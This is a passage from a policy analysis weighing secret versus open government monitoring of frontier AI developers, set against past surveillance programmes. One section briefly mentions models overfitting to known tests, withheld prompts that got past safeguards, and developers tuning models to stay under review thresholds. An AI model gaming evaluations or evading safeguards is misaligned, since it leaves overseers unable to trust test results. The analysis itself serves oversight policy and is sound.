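Flock dropped the border agency to keep its paying customers, and that decision is the best guide to how a volunteer supplier would behave. A cloud company with a few very large AI customers would have even more reason to protect them. Developers might find it hard to switch providers quickly, but some already have alternatives. Nolan reports that Anthropic has computing deals with Amazon's cloud business, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and is hiring people to design its own chips. OpenAI unveiled its own chip in June.

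Google and Microsoft also build their own models. If a rival discovered that either company had been passing on information about the rival's training, it would wonder who else had seen it. An order could keep the supplier reporting after that, but it would not stop developers from encrypting more or moving training to their own data centres.

### If neither company knows

An agency could also intercept a developer's communications or recruit one of its employees. Because the developer does not help with either method, the need to keep its help does not justify hiding them from the public. Exposure would instead threaten the cooperation that the developer gives openly.

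When Google and Yahoo learned that their private links had been tapped, they could not retaliate by refusing directives under Section 702, so the NSA kept its lawful access to foreign targets' accounts. An AI developer that found an agency inside its network could legally stop submitting models for government review the same day, unless it had signed a binding contract. The government would keep whatever it had collected covertly but lose early warning of new capabilities.

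The developer might stay in the programme anyway for fear of losing contracts. But it could do only the minimum, which is a serious problem when officials depend on it to tell them which models exist.

Covert access would also be a security risk. The America First Policy Institute warns that foreign spies want to steal undisclosed models. Those spies could find the government's hidden way into a developer's systems, and the developer's security staff could not guard a weakness they did not know about.

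### How developers differ from the earlier firms

A monitored AI developer would supply information about itself, whereas telephone companies and airlines mostly supplied data about their customers. The developer's customers should therefore be less angry if the monitoring were exposed, provided that officials did not also see users' conversations. Access to those conversations would make the arrangement much more like PRISM.

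The developer itself would have more to fear from the government than AT&T did. AT&T did not expect the NSA to ban its telephone service because of something in the call records. But officials restricted Anthropic's models in June after learning of a weakness in the safeguards, so a developer has an obvious reason to hesitate before volunteering bad news.

The nuclear operators' confidential safety reports are a closer match here than any of the surveillance cases, because compulsory reports might be less useful than voluntary ones. Legal orders kept the telephone programme going, but they would do less for the monitoring of AI developers. An order for call records produces much the same records as a request, whereas an order for a model does not oblige engineers to point out what worries them about it. Officials also cannot demand a model they have never heard of.

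The small number of developers also makes losing any one of them matter more. Five have known testing agreements. If one airline refused to supply passenger records, the TSA could use another's, but nobody else can supply an unreleased OpenAI model. If each of the five had a 10% chance of leaving after an exposure and decided independently, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But they would watch each other closely, so a developer might stay because its rivals had stayed, or they might all leave together.

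A developer could try to guard a secret arrangement with the government as closely as the telegraph companies guarded SHAMROCK, but it would have to hide the arrangement from the researchers who know its models best. The America First Policy Institute estimates that more than half of the researchers at the top companies are foreign nationals, most of whom would presumably have trouble getting security clearances. OpenAI has called for legal protection for whistleblowers.

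Recent government secrets about AI have not lasted long. Reporters had the main points of the unpublished framework within two days, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic reportedly leaked, and two former officials told the Associated Press about the testing centre's new reporting line. Some of these leaks seem to have come from the government, so stricter secrecy inside the companies would not have prevented them. In the earlier cases, employees rarely determined whether a firm stopped cooperating. At an AI developer, they are more likely to affect how soon the public finds out.

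### Reasons for secrecy that the record cannot test

No official seems to have claimed that developers would leave if the unpublished framework were made public, so its secrecy should not count as an example of the cooperation argument. Three other reasons for secrecy come up more often.

Preventing evasion is the most persuasive of these reasons for secrecy. Models can "overfit" to widely circulated tests and do well on familiar questions without having the general ability the tests should measure. Scale AI, which developed a chemistry test with CAISSI, kept the data for its 600 questions private partly for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The GAO likewise withheld the prompts that had got past the safeguards. A developer that knew the exact threshold for government review could also adjust a model to stay just under it.

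The historical record provides little evidence about evasion because it covers what the suppliers did, and the people under surveillance were mostly someone else. In the telephone programme, the agencies could tell AT&T about the surveillance without warning a suspect. An AI developer is both the supplier and the subject, so telling it about the monitoring gives it a chance to hide things. That is an argument for covert collection that the telephone cases could not have tested. Smugglers were already checking servers for trackers before the press reported on the trackers, which is weak evidence that determined evaders may not need a leak.

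Trade secrets are a concern, since a model's design and training methods may be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The June order includes confidentiality rules for this reason, and Exemption 4 already lets agencies withhold much of this information. How much a rival would learn from a particular document is a technical question that no case in the record helps answer.

The government may also want to deny information to foreign rivals. A Semafor columnist argues that the framework is meant to give the government a head start on new capabilities, which could help it attack and defend computer systems and is "something you’d want to keep private anyway". If a model finds an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use, publishing the flaw before anyone has repaired it would be reckless. Outsiders cannot check how much such secrecy protects, because the examples that would prove it are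 classified.

These reasons mostly justify hiding details. An agency can keep its test questions, a developer's trade secrets and a list of software flaws private while the public knows that the programme exists and which law governs it. The risk of evasion can justify hiding the monitoring itself, but only where officials suspect a developer of concealing something. They could then seek a warrant, as export agents sometimes do before they hide a tracker.

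### The best case for secrecy

The case for secrecy begins with the government's dependence on a few AI companies. No statute compels them to cooperate, and the government has no other source for what they know. Some firms that volunteered data in the past did stop when the public found out. The record also leaves out firms that never joined because they expected a leak, so it may understate how much the risk of exposure discourages cooperation.

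A secret arrangement might also give officials information that a developer would never share openly. A company may admit privately that a model has behaved alarmingly, but not if customers, investors and plaintiffs' lawyers will read about it. Getting such warnings a few months earlier could be very useful if the models are as dangerous as some officials fear.

This case depends on the secret lasting. Suppose that *S* developers would take part in a secret programme, *O* would take part in an open one, and *A* would remain after a secret programme was exposed. Let *s* be the probability that the secret holds. Secrecy keeps more developers on average only if

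*s* × *S* + (1 − *s*) × *A* > *O*

which, as long as *S* is larger than *A*, means that

*s* > (*O* − *A*) / (*S* − *A*)

Suppose five developers would join a programme secretly, four would join openly, and two would stay after an exposure. Secrecy then keeps more developers on average only if the secret has a better than 67% chance of holding. With a 10% risk of exposure each year, the chance that it survives four years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is slightly too low. The figures are invented, but the formula shows which facts matter. The historical cases offer some evidence on *A*, the number that stay, and almost none on how many more firms join because a programme is secret.

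### The best case for openness

There is some direct evidence on *O* for AI developers. Five have publicly agreed to government testing, two of them more than two years ago, and there is no report that any has left because the public knows. If as many developers would join openly as secretly, then *O* equals *S*, and secrecy is not worth any risk of exposure. But developers might agree to less in public than they would in private, and the pressure on Anthropic makes it hard to say how freely any of them takes part.

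OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models on the day Trump signed the June order, The Decoder reported. That would go further than the present system. OpenAI's motives may be mixed, since large companies can afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones. But a developer that publicly asks the government to inspect its products is unlikely to stop cooperating because the public learns of the inspections.

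Secrecy can also keep firms out. Semafor noted that companies missing from the August briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join a programme whose rules they had not seen. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators pressed the administration for details and argued that clear standards would strengthen national security by giving companies a reason to build and use trusted American models. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked for the framework's release on 9 September. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups asked the administration to develop the framework openly as well as publish it.

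The risk of abuse is a stronger reason for openness than anything in the record on cooperation. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delays a company's release to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but the NSA's use of SHAMROCK against American activists makes such worries reasonable.

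On balance, the evidence supports making the existence and legal basis of any monitoring public while keeping test questions, trade secrets and unrepaired software flaws private. The SWIFT agreement works roughly this way. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would do something similar for AI. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, extendable by another 30. Developers might accept this review more readily than the bill's requirement that they generally carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model.
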